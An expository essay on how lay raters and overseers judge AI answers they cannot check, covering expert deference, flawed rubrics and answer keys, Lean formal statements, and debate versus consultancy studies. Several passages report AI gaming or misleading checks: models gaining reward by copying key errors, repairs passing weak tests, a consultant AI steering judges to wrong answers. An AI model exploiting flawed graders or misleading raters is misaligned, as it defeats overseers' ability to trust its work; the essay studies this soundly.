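In a better version, the novice picks an adviser at random on each question, with a higher chance for advisers with more weight, and uses a gentler penalty suited to the number of questions, $T$. The novice's expected number of mistakes then exceeds the best adviser's by at most $\sqrt{(T \ln N)/2}$. With ten advisers, that limit is about 11 extra mistakes in 100 questions, but only about 107 in 10,000, or roughly 1%.

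The guarantee is only relative. Huang's *Track Records* makes this point about two philosophical proposals that use methods of this kind. If every adviser shares a misconception, the novice will share it too. The method also needs feedback on which answers were right, because the weights never change without it. If the compactness rater supplied that feedback, the method would shift weight from the mathematicians to whoever thinks that compact means small.

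Huang also shows that even perfect track records can mislead people who use them too early. In her simulation, a community of scientists estimates how often a biased coin lands heads. At each step, every scientist tosses the coin once and updates their opinion. Everyone can see everyone else's record, and most scientists also move towards the average opinion of the colleagues whose predictions have been best so far. Over 600 runs, the scientists ended up less accurate on average than in a version where nobody took advice, and the most trusted scientists were much less reliably the most accurate.

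Early on, some scientists have good records because they were lucky, and their opinions spread. After that, everyone's opinions are so similar that the records can't distinguish the scientists well. Suppose the coin lands heads 70% of the time. On the squared-error measure that Huang uses, predicting 70% gives an average penalty of 0.21 per toss, and predicting 72% gives 0.2104. Detecting that difference would take very many tosses. When the scientists waited for 50 tosses before taking any advice, their accuracy improved greatly.

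An outsider who used the weighting method to follow these scientists would still do nearly as well as the best of them. But the best of them may do worse than if the scientists had thought for themselves for longer. So a developer who consults several experts should probably collect their answers before letting them see each other's.

### Replacing your reasons or adding to them

Once a rater has found an expert, they have to decide how much weight to give their own opinion. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski holds that an authority's judgment should replace a person's own reasons for or against a belief. On this view, a rater who learns that a topologist says no should give no weight to the thought that (0,1) looks small. Alternatively, the rater could treat the topologist's judgment as very strong evidence and weigh it with their other evidence. Grundmann defends replacement and cites an opponent,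 Jennifer Lackey, who thinks of experts as advisers rather than authorities.

Grundmann argues that recognising an expert gives a layperson a reason to believe what the expert says and a reason to stop relying on their own reasoning. Because the expert has more evidence and reasons about it better, a layperson who departed from the expert's view on the basis of their own reasoning would probably be making a mistake.

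The two policies often lead to the same verdict. Suppose a topologist is right 95% of the time on questions like this one, and the rater's hunches are right 55% of the time and are independent of the topologist's answers. The topologist says no, and the rater's hunch is yes. Under replacement, the probability of "no" is 95%. If the rater adds the hunch to the topologist's answer, the odds in favour of "no" fall from 19 to 1 to about 15.5 to 1, or a probability of 94%.

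Adding works badly when raters overestimate their own reliability. If the rater believed that their hunches were right 97% of the time, the same calculation would give "no" a probability of only 37%, and they would overrule the topologist. This mistake is plausible because people often think they understand things better than they do, and the compactness rater finds the question easy. Replacement protects raters from it because they only need to recognise that the expert is more reliable than they are, without estimating their own reliability in detail.

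The case for adding is that laypeople sometimes know something relevant that the expert doesn't. If a doctor prescribes penicillin, a patient who remembers being allergic to it shouldn't set that memory aside. A defender of replacement can say that the patient should tell the doctor and then accept the doctor's revised judgment, which is good advice if the doctor is available. A rater who has only an expert's written verdict can't ask for a revision, so they need some way to notice that the expert misread the question or made a slip. Grundmann's version of replacement lets laypeople stop trusting an expert who shows signs of fraud, bias or a vested interest. It seems reasonable to treat signs of carelessness the same way, and to set aside only the layperson's own attempts to do the expert's job.

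### Letting the expert decide

An expert may also be unsure. If a doctor is 80% confident that an AI's answer is safe to give to patients, the rater still has to approve or reject it. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) examines when you should be willing to let such an expert make your decisions.

A natural rule, which philosophers call *Reflection*, is to make your probability match the expert's, whatever it turns out to be. This causes problems when experts are *modest*, meaning they aren't certain that their own opinion is the one worth deferring to. If you know whose opinion that is and the expert doesn't, you shouldn't simply copy them. The usual fix is to adopt the opinion the expert would have if they also knew whose opinion to defer to.

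Dorst and colleagues show that the repaired rule is too weak. Imagine an expert who gives an answer a 20% chance of being right when it is right, and an 80% chance when it is wrong. If you told this expert which of those two opinions was theirs, they could work out the truth, so the repaired rule allows you to defer to them. But you would lose every bet they placed for you.

Their own condition is *Total Trust*:

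$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\big(X \mid \mathbb{E}(X) \ge t\big) \ge t$$

Here $X$ is any quantity, such as the payoff from approving an answer, $\mathbb{E}(X)$ is the expert's estimate of it, and $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ denotes your estimate. If you learn only that the expert's estimate of $X$ is at least $t$, Total Trust requires your estimate to be at least $t$ too, for every $X$ and $t$.

They prove that this condition is equivalent to a willingness to hand over decisions. If you totally trust an expert, you expect the expert's choice in any decision to be at least as good as your own. If you don't, there is some decision you would rather make yourself. To see why, suppose you expect $X$ to be worth less than $t$ in the cases where the expert rates it at $t$ or more, and the choice is between $X$ and a fixed payment slightly below $t$. The expert will take $X$ in just those cases, so you expect to do better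 by always taking the payment. They also prove that Total Trust is equivalent to always expecting the expert's estimates to be more accurate than yours.

One of their examples can be turned into a rating task. The rater thinks an answer is equally likely to be right or wrong. If it is right, the expert will be 90% confident that it is right; if it is wrong, 80% confident that it is wrong. Approving a right answer gains 1 point, approving a wrong one loses 5, and rejecting an answer scores 0.

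Suppose a rater gains 1 point for approving a right answer, loses 5 for approving a wrong one, and scores 0 for rejecting. If the answer is equally likely to be right or wrong, a rater working alone expects to lose 2 points by approving, so they reject it. An expert who is 90% confident in the answer expects to gain 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 by approving, so they approve it. An expert who thinks the answer is probably wrong rejects it. The rater therefore expects 0.5 points from letting the expert decide, since half the time the answer is right and the expert approves it. If approving a wrong answer loses 10 points, even the 90% confident expert rejects, because 0.9 − 1 is negative. The rater then expects 0, the same as without the expert.

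The rater could do even better in that last case. The expert is 90% confident only when the answer is right, so a rater who knew this would approve whenever they heard "90%". Under Total Trust, letting the expert decide is at least as good as ignoring the expert. Using the expert's opinion as evidence can be better than either if the rater knows how the expert's confidence relates to the truth, but a novice rarely knows this.

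An expert can be right most of the time and still not deserve Total Trust. Suppose an expert is always 99% confident that an answer is right or 99% confident that it is wrong, but is correct only 80% of the time. If a correct approval earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 10, the expert expects to gain 0.89 points from approving an answer they believe in. The rater should expect to lose 1.2 points per approval (0.8 − 2 = −1.2) and would do better to reject everything, even though the expert is much more accurate than a guess. With smaller penalties for mistakes, it would make sense to follow the same expert. A rater should therefore ask how often the expert is right when they say they are certain, as well as how often they are right overall.

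Dorst and colleagues note that most trust covers only some questions. You might let a weather forecaster decide whether you take an umbrella but not whether you throw out last week's bananas. A rater could let a topologist decide whether an answer about compactness is correct, but still judge for themselves whether a beginner would find it clear.

Total Trust depends on what the rater believes about the expert, and those beliefs can be wrong. For example, a person who is certain that a guru knows everything satisfies Total Trust even if the guru is often wrong.

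## Rubrics, answer keys and formal statements

Even good experts can't check every answer, because a model produces answers far faster than doctors or mathematicians can read them. Developers therefore ask experts to write down their standards so that lay raters or computer programs can apply them.

The written version usually leaves something out. For the compactness question, a mathematician could write "no" in an answer key, but a rater using that key would also reward an answer that says "no" for a bad reason. The mathematician could instead write a *rubric*, a list of things a good answer should do, and include "points out that the interval lacks its endpoints", but an answer can do that and still conclude that the interval is compact.

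### Rubrics and the doctors who apply them

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, uses rubrics to test how well AI models answer health questions. Physicians wrote the criteria, and another AI model normally marks each one as met or not met. The developers also had physicians grade a large sample by hand to see whether they agreed with the model.

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed that sample, which contains 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians on 34 criteria. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the criterion-response pairs.

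The physicians agreed on 77.5% of cases, which is only a little over a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement. They marked criteria as met 77% of the time, and two people ticking boxes at random at that rate would agree on 0.77² + 0.23², or about 65%, of cases. (This treats every case as having two graders, though the average was 2.06.) HealthBench itself reports agreement of 55% to 75%, both between physicians and between a physician and the AI grader.

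Doctors disagree about as much in other areas of medicine. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists reading breast biopsies agreed on 75% of them, but on 48% of one borderline type. They also cite field trials of the American psychiatric manual, in which agreement on major depression was 28% of the way from chance to perfect agreement, even though the manual lists the symptoms to count.

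Little of the disagreement came from a few unusually strict or lenient physicians, so a developer could not remove much of it by dropping them. Differences between physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in marks, and excluding the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points. Differences between criteria accounted for 15.8% of the variation, and the rest depended on the particular case.

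The odds that physicians disagreed were about 2.5 times higher when a conversation left out relevant information or was ambiguous, but no higher when the medicine itself was uncertain. This suggests developers could reduce disagreement by describing the patient more fully, though missing information explained only about 3% of the variation.

Disagreement was highest, at 30%, for criteria about whether a response should have asked for more context. This makes sense, because a doctor who writes "asks for more information when needed" leaves the grader to decide when it is needed, which is the hardest part. A lay rater could apply a more specific criterion, such as "asks whether the patient takes blood thinners", but it will be irrelevant to some patients and miss a different danger in others.

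### Where answer keys go wrong

Answer keys are easier to apply, since a program can compare two letters or two numbers. The hard part is getting the key right.

In 2023, Rein and colleagues took unusual care in checking the questions for GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. After a specialist wrote a question, two other specialists in the same field tried to answer it, and the writer could revise it between their attempts. Three skilled people from other fields also tried, with access to the web. They spent over half an hour per question on average and got 34% right, compared with 25% for guessing. The specialists got 65%, or 74% after discounting clear mistakes that they later recognised.

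The gap between the two groups is good evidence that the questions require expertise and that lay raters can't fully replace it with a search engine. But specialists who scored 74% still disagreed with the key on many questions, and the score can't show which was wrong. This mattered less when models did worse than the specialists. Leading models now do much better, so their remaining "errors" may well be errors in the key.

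Humanity's Last Exam, which the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI assembled from specialists' questions, had more trouble with its answer key. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that about 30% of the exam's chemistry and biology answers were likely wrong. The exam's organisers later estimated that experts disagreed with the key on about 18% of questions in biology, chemistry and health, and about 15% overall. *HLE-Verified* (2026) provides a corrected version of the exam, separates out disputed questions that specialists still have to resolve, and measures how much the flaws had distorted models' reported scores.

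The organisers' selection method probably made this worse. They kept questions that leading models got wrong, and a correct answer is marked wrong if the key is wrong. Suppose specialists submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong keys, and models can answer 80% of the rest. The filter removes 760 of the 950 good questions but keeps nearly all of the bad ones. About 240 questions remain, and roughly 21% of them have wrong keys, up from 5% at the start.

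### Grading against a fallible key

Wrong keys also change which system looks best. Suppose a set of yes/no questions has a key written by experts who are right 90% of the time. A system that is right 97% of the time, and whose errors are independent of theirs, matches the key when both are right or both are wrong:

$$0.97 \times 0.90 + 0.03 \times 0.10 = 0.873 + 0.003 = 0.876$$

The system scores 87.6%. A perfect system would score 90%, and one that copied the experts, including their mistakes, would score 100%. The copy deserves the highest score if the experts' verdict is what makes an answer correct, but if their verdict is only evidence of correctness, the scoring ranks the worst of the three systems first.

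A system can benefit from copying only some of the experts' mistakes. Suppose another system is right 92% of the time but shares half of the experts' errors. It matches the key on 5% of the questions because both are wrong. Its other errors fall on another 3%, where the experts were right, which leaves 87% where both are right. It therefore matches the key on 92% of the questions, compared with 87.6% for the more accurate system. This could easily happen when a model has learned from the same textbooks as the people who wrote the key.

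Training against such a key is worse than ranking with it, because the model loses reward each time it corrects the experts and can gain up to ten points by learning their mistakes.

If the errors really are independent, a developer with a limited budget for experts should first send them the questions on which the 97% system disagrees with the key. These make up 12.4% of all questions. The system is right on 9.7% of all questions and the key on 2.7%, so the key is wrong in about 78% of the disagreements. But this check finds no errors in the key if the system is a copy of the experts, because it never disagrees with them.

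### Tests that reject working programs

Software developers write down their standards as tests, which run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected outputs. In SWE-bench, the best-known benchmark of this sort, an AI system receives a description of a fault in a real open-source program and must repair it. The repair counts as correct if it passes tests that human developers wrote.

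Some tests are too lenient. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) describes a fault in seaborn, a library for drawing charts, which mishandled missing values when fitting a curve to pairs of numbers. The test for the repair only tried pairs in which both numbers were missing, so an incorrect repair passed. A repair that deleted missing values from each list of numbers separately would pass such a test, but it would mispair the remaining numbers when only one number in a pair was missing. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) also found incorrect repairs that passed every test the developers had written, and partly blamed vague descriptions of the fault.

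Other tests reject programs that work. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that engineers had already screened. OpenAI picked 138 tasks on which models' results varied between attempts, and collected at least six reviews of each from experienced engineers. The reviewers found tests that accepted only one way of writing the repair, and tests that checked for requirements missing from the task description. OpenAI reported serious flaws in about 59% of the audited tasks. The rate for the whole set is probably lower, because OpenAI deliberately picked troublesome tasks, but even if the other 362 were perfect, about one in six of the 500 would be seriously flawed.

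Adding more tests can add more of these mistakes. For *SWE-ABS* (2026), researchers generated harder tests for the same 500 tasks. On inspection, they found that new tests in 53 tasks depended on incidental behaviour of the reference repair, and they revised or removed those tests. The strengthened tests then rejected 2,184 of 11,041 repairs that had previously passed. Many of those repairs were probably wrong, but the count may include correct repairs that the new tests wrongly rejected.

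Anyone who writes tests from a single working repair can mistakenly require details that other correct repairs don't share. For example, if the repair raises an error with a certain wording and the test checks for that wording, a different repair with a clearer message fails. A lay rater who sees "failed" next to that repair cannot tell that the program works.

### What a proof checker settles

Tests check only some inputs, whereas a proof covers every case. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, an author writes a formal statement and a proof of it. A small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows. If the kernel accepts a proof that (0,1) isn't compact, the rater doesn't need to follow the argument about open covers, and it doesn't matter who or what wrote the proof.

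The kernel checks only whether the proof establishes the formal statement. Somebody still has to judge whether that statement expresses the original question, and that judgment is easy to get wrong.

Lean's natural numbers are 0, 1, 2 and so on. By convention, subtracting one natural number from another always gives a natural number, so Lean returns 0 whenever the ordinary answer would be negative. For example, 3 − 5 is 0, and the kernel will accept a proof that n − (n+1) = 0 for every n, although n − (n+1) is −1 in ordinary arithmetic.

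Experienced users know this convention, but other people may read the symbols as ordinary arithmetic. Suppose a bank asks an AI system to prove that its software never lets a customer overdraw. The system states this as "balance − withdrawal ≥ 0" and uses natural numbers. The proof is valid but trivial, because no natural number is below 0. It holds even for a £50 balance and a £1 million withdrawal, so it doesn't show whether the software prevents overdrafts.

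In *LeanReviewBench*, Qiu, Shen and colleagues (2026) describe a subtler case from a real statistics project. The theorem concerns random gains, like those in a fair betting game, where the expected gain in each round is zero given everything known beforehand. An early version of the formal statement also required each round's gain to be known beforehand. If you already know your gain, and its expected value given what you know is zero, then your gain is zero. The theorem was therefore true but applied only to games in which nobody wins or loses anything. The project's developers later repaired it in a change titled "Fix vacuity".

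### The October 2026 release

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts that an internal model had produced on 372 open problems in mathematics. OpenAI said it had fully solved 63% of these problems and solved special cases of another 27%. According to its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had tried about 4,000 problems.

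There were far too many manuscripts for referees to read quickly, and some were hard to read at all. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), Melissa Lee quotes a senior colleague who said that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown one of them "straight into the bin". OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces all three withdrawals to one sign error, which invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on.

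About 42% of the results came with a Lean proof, and Lean is good at catching sign errors. But four days after the release, when Leech and colleagues wrote, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

For some results, the formal statement is quick to check. One of the manuscripts proves that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. The paper is 199 pages long, but Leech and colleagues point out that the formal statement takes nine lines and uses the definition of the zeta function from Lean's standard mathematical library. A mathematician who couldn't find or even follow the proof can check those nine lines.

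Other statements are much harder to check. *MechAlign* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) examines a manuscript whose main theorem says that a certain kind of two-dimensional geometric object exists, made of triangles, edges and points, with no solid pieces. In Lean, the theorem is a single line that refers to a definition called "MainStatement", which refers to other definitions. Shen and colleagues wrote a tool that collects the definitions a statement depends on, in this case 24 of the 4,550 in the relevant files. Nothing in them requires the object to be two-dimensional, so the Lean proof establishes less than the manuscript's theorem.

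OpenAI acknowledges the omission in its notes on the project. But when Shen and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, access to the whole project and asked it to review the statement, it focused on details of the proof and wrongly reported a match.

They made a preliminary review of 201 main results from 173 of the release's Lean projects. They mostly compared the formal statements with descriptions in the Lean files, not with the manuscripts, and they don't give an overall rate of mismatches. It is therefore unclear how common cases like this one are.

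### Who checks the definitions?

DeMillo and Lipton (2026) argue in *The Industrialization of Noise* that the release repeats an old mistake. In a 1979 essay with Alan Perlis, they argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem by reading, criticising and reusing its proof, and that formal derivations can't replace this. Part of their new objection is about specification. Somebody has to translate an informal problem into exact definitions before Lean can check anything, and a model that slightly misreads the problem can produce a flawless proof of the wrong thing. Mathematicians then spend days checking whether the AI understood the question.

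Their example is Leonhard Euler's formula for solids with flat faces. If you count the corners, subtract the edges and add the faces, you get 2. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But a picture frame gives 0, and a cube with a cube-shaped hole inside gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. Euler hadn't thought of such solids, and mathematicians needed about a century of counterexamples and arguments to work out which solids the formula covers.

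The example supports the objection less than they suggest. If Euler had tried to prove his formula in Lean for every solid with flat faces, he would have failed, because that statement is false. If he had proved it only for solids without holes or dents, anyone could have read the restriction in the definition. A reader could still see the word "polyhedron" and assume that the theorem covers picture frames. That is a real danger, but avoiding it takes much less work than checking a long proof.

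DeMillo and Lipton also expect that, for interesting theorems, refining the definitions will never reach a point where they can be declared free of faults. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) is a good counterexample. AI agents wrote all the Lean code for a difficult theorem used in quantum complexity theory. The team and one of the original paper's authors then audited the final statement and every definition under it, down to Lean's most basic terms. They were able to finish the audit, although it required experts.

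*The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) argues that DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis were right that mathematicians accept theorems through a social process, but wrong about where it would end up. That process now begins with the formal statement. In *Asking the Right Question*, Miranda (2026) recommends the same division of work for overseeing AI in general, with the computer checking the answer and a human checking the question. He doubts that people can delegate deciding what they want to ask.

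The software that checks proofs can also be wrong. DeMillo and Lipton report that AI agents found bugs that let Lean accept false proofs, including a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. An independent checker missed the errors too. But programmers can find and fix a checker's bug once for everybody, whereas someone has to check the statement of each new theorem.

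An obvious idea is to have AI check the statements as well. Qiu and colleagues tested six models on 197 pairs of informal claims and formal statements from 18 Lean projects, and the best model judged 82.7% of them correctly. In 110 of the pairs, the statement didn't match the claim, so a reviewer who always answered "mismatch" would have scored 56%. (They went looking for discrepancies, so the 110 says nothing about how often formal statements go wrong.)

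The 82.7% also depends on an answer key that may contain errors. GPT-6 Astra proposed the reference judgments, and a human settled the uncertain cases. The best-scoring model, GPT-6.1 Sol, comes from the same company. If the two models tend to make the same mistakes, some of their agreement may be on wrong judgments. Human review of uncertain cases would miss errors like Astra's confident misreading of the two-dimensional case.

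### When the written proof and the Lean proof differ

Even when the formal statement matches the written one exactly, a Lean proof does not show that the written proof is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, asked Astra to turn a faulty proof into Lean. The theorem was that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The written proof wrongly factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the original equals 1. Astra used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), to produce a Lean proof that the kernel accepted. The theorem is true and the Lean proof is sound, but a student who took the Lean proof as confirmation of the written one would have learned a false factorisation.

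Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's separate proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. In one step, the written proof bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean theorem needs five. They claim only that the Lean code doesn't confirm the written proof, not that the proof is wrong.

A Lean certificate would justify marking a conclusion correct, but not the explanation given for it. This matters to a lay rater because people usually rate explanations as well as conclusions.

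In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman says he believes results verified in Lean, but calls this basically an appeal to authority because he hasn't convinced himself that they are true. A lay rater who can't follow the proof has to rely on some authority anyway, and Lean is a better one than most. But Lean is reliable only about the formal statement, so the rater needs someone else to confirm that this statement matches the original claim.

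A rater can make that person's job easier by asking how the formal statement treats familiar examples. Does this definition of "compact" include [0,1] and exclude (0,1)? Can the theorem about fair games apply to a game where somebody wins £10? Can a customer with £50 satisfy the bank's condition and withdraw £1 million? An expert, or an AI system working in Lean, can answer each question with a short proof. But a rater would have to know that dimension mattered to think of asking whether the geometric object could have a solid piece.

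## How non-experts rate answers they cannot check

Most answers people rate have no Lean proof, and many have no rubric or answer key. The rater reads the answer, perhaps questions the model or searches the web, and decides. Since 2022, several teams have tested how well this works by giving people questions outside their expertise and comparing their verdicts with answers already settled by experts.

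A rater's overall accuracy can be misleading in these experiments. If a model is right 90% of the time, a rater who approves everything will also be right 90% of the time. But right and wrong answers then get the same mark, so training on those marks can't make the model more accurate. A useful rater approves right answers more often than wrong ones, so it helps to look at the two approval rates separately.

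### Chatting with an unreliable assistant

Bowman and colleagues hired ten people for their sandwiching experiment. Five answered exam questions from MMLU, a benchmark that covers school, university and professional subjects. The other five answered questions about 5,000-word stories from QuALITY, a reading test, and had at most five minutes per question, which is not enough time to read the story. Each person answered 100 questions while chatting with a language model and another 100 without it.

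| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57% | 59% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Published estimates for experts | 90% | 93.5% |

People working with the model did better than either the people or the model alone, which was encouraging, but the results cover only eight people. The researchers left out the best performer in each group because those two had scored 84% and 89% without help, too high to count as non-experts. Participants also saw the right answer after every question, which wouldn't happen if nobody knew it. They became too confident as well. On 84 of the exam questions, their combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, but only 81% of those answers were right.

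In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the conversations and found that, on the exam questions, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages before a right answer and 5.6 before a wrong one. In a repeat of the experiment, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. You might expect the opposite pattern if participants had been catching the model's mistakes by cross-examining it. Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants may have answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest.

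A rough calculation shows that with that strategy, participants could have scored as well as they did with the model without catching any of its mistakes. Each question had four options, so someone who knows 43% of the answers and guesses the rest will score 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.25, or about 57%, which is what participants scored alone. If they take the model's answer whenever they don't know, and the model is right on 57% of those questions, they will score 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.57, or about 75%, which is what participants scored with the model.

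The calculation is optimistic because it assumes that people can tell what they know and that the model does as well on the questions they find hard as on the rest. The evidence from message counts isn't conclusive, since hard questions probably lead to both longer conversations and more errors. But if the explanation is right, the benefit came from combining the raters' knowledge with the model's, and it will shrink as models learn more of what their raters know.

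On the story questions, by contrast, longer conversations were no less accurate, and the same calculation predicts 72% accuracy, below the 77% that participants achieved. Participants could check some of what the model told them by asking for a quotation and then searching the story for it.

### A model that is right three times in four

Recchia and colleagues then ran two studies of their own on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the artificial language Lojban, all subjects that most people know little about.

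The researchers recruited 192 people online for the first study. Each person answered four two-option questions, one per subject. For each question, they gave a probability for each option, chatted with GPT-3.5 (an early OpenAI model), and then gave their probabilities again. They spent a median of about seven minutes per question. The researchers told them that the model was usually but not always right. When asked the questions directly beforehand, the model had answered exactly three of each person's four correctly.

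Participants were right 55% of the time before the chat and 71% afterwards. They would have scored 75% by accepting the model's original answer every time.

Participants were much less accurate when the model was wrong. The model had been wrong on one question per person, or 192 in all, and participants got 72 of these right, or 37.5%. Given their overall score, they must have been right about 82% of the time when the model was right. They therefore went along with most of its answers, whether right or wrong. Their judgments are a weak training signal, but still better than automatic approval, which would have scored higher and taught the model nothing.

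Even the 72 successes overstate how well people caught mistakes. In 20 of them, the model switched to arguing for the right answer during the chat. In another 12, the participant learned nothing useful, clicked the wrong button, already knew the answer or looked it up against the rules. That leaves 40 cases, about a fifth of the model's errors, in which people found a contradiction in the model's replies or pieced the answer together from them. Newer models contradict themselves less, so this method probably works less well now, and it wouldn't work at all against a model that is wrong but consistent.

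Half of the participants had first read two arguments by the model, one for each option. They scored 73% overall, compared with 69% for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But they did clearly better when the model was wrong, and Recchia and colleagues found no matching loss when it was right. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison in advance, so it needs repeating, but the result makes sense because someone who has read a decent case for the other option has a reason to doubt the model. These participants' stated probabilities were less accurate overall, probably because that doubt made them rely less on a model that was usually right.

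The researchers also told half of the participants that they could earn a £6 bonus if imitating their way of questioning raised another AI model's accuracy by at least 10 percentage points. The offer made no measurable difference, and nobody's method reached the target.

### Research that confirms the answer

The second study gave people better tools and more time than the first study's seven minutes with a chatbot. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks, at $17.50 per question. Participants first gave their own probabilities, then revised them after reading an answer by GPT-4, which was again right 75% of the time. They then spent about 20 minutes searching the web without AI and revised their probabilities once more. Half of the participants also received a list of things to look up, which GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer.

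People with the list were right 73% of the time and people without it 74%. Experts who reviewed the lists thought only about 40% of the suggestions would help a non-expert. Another ten people searched the web without seeing GPT-4's answer and scored 73%. So, on average, people who searched did no better when they also read GPT-4's answer, and no better than if they had just accepted it.

Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer when they read it, and their confidence rose further after their research. It rose even when the answer was wrong, though less than when it was right. Research still made participants more confident in wrong answers in the later part of the study, when they could earn $15 for every correct answer.

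Two biases could explain this. *Automation bias* is a tendency to assume a machine's answer is right and to pay too little attention to evidence against it. *Confirmation bias* is a tendency to look for evidence that fits what you already believe and to give it too much weight.

One of the Lojban questions shows how honest research can go wrong. It asked which of two sentences better translates "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." The sentences were identical except for one word, *klaku* in one and *krixa* in the other. GPT-4 translated the opening words as "At the funeral, I" and then explained the difference between *klaku* and *krixa*. Both points were on its list of things to check. A participant who confirmed the translation of the opening words might well trust GPT-4's answer more. But both sentences began with those words, so translating them correctly was no evidence for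 either sentence, and only the meanings of *klaku* and *krixa* could settle the question.

Recchia and colleagues suspect that participants often grew more confident after confirming any part of an answer. A wrong answer usually contains many true statements, so a rater who checks statements at random will mostly find support for it.

The individual scores also suggest that people stuck closely to GPT-4's answers. Two of the ten people who never saw those answers scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 who did, and another two scored only 50% and 58%. Most of the 106 scored within a few points of 74%, as you would expect if they had usually kept GPT-4's answer. GPT-4 may have helped the weakest researchers and held back the strongest, but ten people are too few to prove it.

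This suggests that developers could take the simple precaution of asking raters to research a question before showing them the model's answer. It wouldn't help a rater who can guess what the model will say, and Recchia and colleagues worry about that case. Someone checking whether a powerful model is safe probably knows that the model will claim to be safe, and may start out believing it because the model is so competent at everything else.

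### One adviser or two

In both of those studies, the AI gave the answer it favoured, but other researchers have assigned it an answer to defend. In *consultancy*, one AI argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time. In *debate*, two AIs argue for opposing answers, and researchers hope that a false claim is harder to defend than to expose.

Michael and colleagues (2023) and Khan and colleagues (2024) compared debate with consultancy, using stories that the debaters could read and the judges couldn't. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) explains that judges were less accurate under consultancy, and that many of the human judges' errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. In a debate, the opponent has a reason to quote the missing passage. Khan and colleagues also found that judges agreed more often with stronger consultants, which made the judges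 less accurate.

Stories are an easy case for debate, because a quotation from the text can settle the matter. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested a harder case, in which 68 people judged claims about COVID-19, such as whether homemade masks filter less well than surgical ones. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical of those views. Participants could question the AIs, which cited published sources. The study included 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

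Debate raised accuracy from 63% to 70%, while consultancy lowered it slightly, from 61% to 60%. Rahman and colleagues also published results for right and wrong consultants, and combining their subgroups gives the following:

| | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 63% | 70% |
| Consultant argued for the right answer | 62% | 84% |
| Consultant argued for the wrong answer | 61% | 37% |

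These figures are close to the 82% and 37.5% from the chats with GPT-3.5, although the subjects and models were different. People who began with the right answer kept it only 49% of the time when the consultant argued against it.

The table also shows that consultancy's poor average depends on making the consultant wrong half the time. If a consultant is right with probability $q$, and people react to it as they did here, consultancy beats debate when

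$$0.84q + 0.37(1-q) > 0.70$$

This is true when $q$ is above about 70%. At 75%, consultancy would score 72%. This may be why Recchia and colleagues, whose models were right 75% of the time, found it hard to improve on just giving people the model's answer.

The better method depends on the goal. Listening to a model that is usually right may be enough to get as many right answers as possible. Debate looks much better for finding out when the model is wrong, because people were right only 37% of the time when a lone adviser misled them. Debate would probably score below 70% on the questions a model gets wrong, since those tend to be hard, but it would have to fall to 37% to do as badly.

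Debate had a 15-point advantage over consultancy for people with mainstream views. For sceptics, the advantage was about 5 points, which could be chance.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger study with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5. Each of the 507 participants judged only one question, so they couldn't learn from earlier ones. The questions covered ten scientific and technological subjects that few people know much about. In each condition, about half of the participants started with a false general belief about their subject, for example that supersonic passenger aircraft had never existed.

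Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41% to 58%, while consultancy left it roughly unchanged, at 51% before and 49% after. The gain from debate is statistically significant, but random guessing between the two options would also have raised accuracy from 41% to 50%, and 58% is still too low to rely on when approving a medical answer.

Carro and colleagues also tested whether the benefit of reading a debate carried over to other questions. Some participants, for instance, read a debate about American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s and then answered a question about an accident in 2000. They were right 58% of the time, which the researchers take as a sign that the benefit did carry over. This is weak evidence, because the result was not clearly better than chance.

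Combining several people's judgments helped more. The accuracy of groups of judges, with votes weighted by confidence, rose from 46% before the debate to 65% after it. Letting people discuss the debate did not improve accuracy, which was 63% before the discussion and 62% after.

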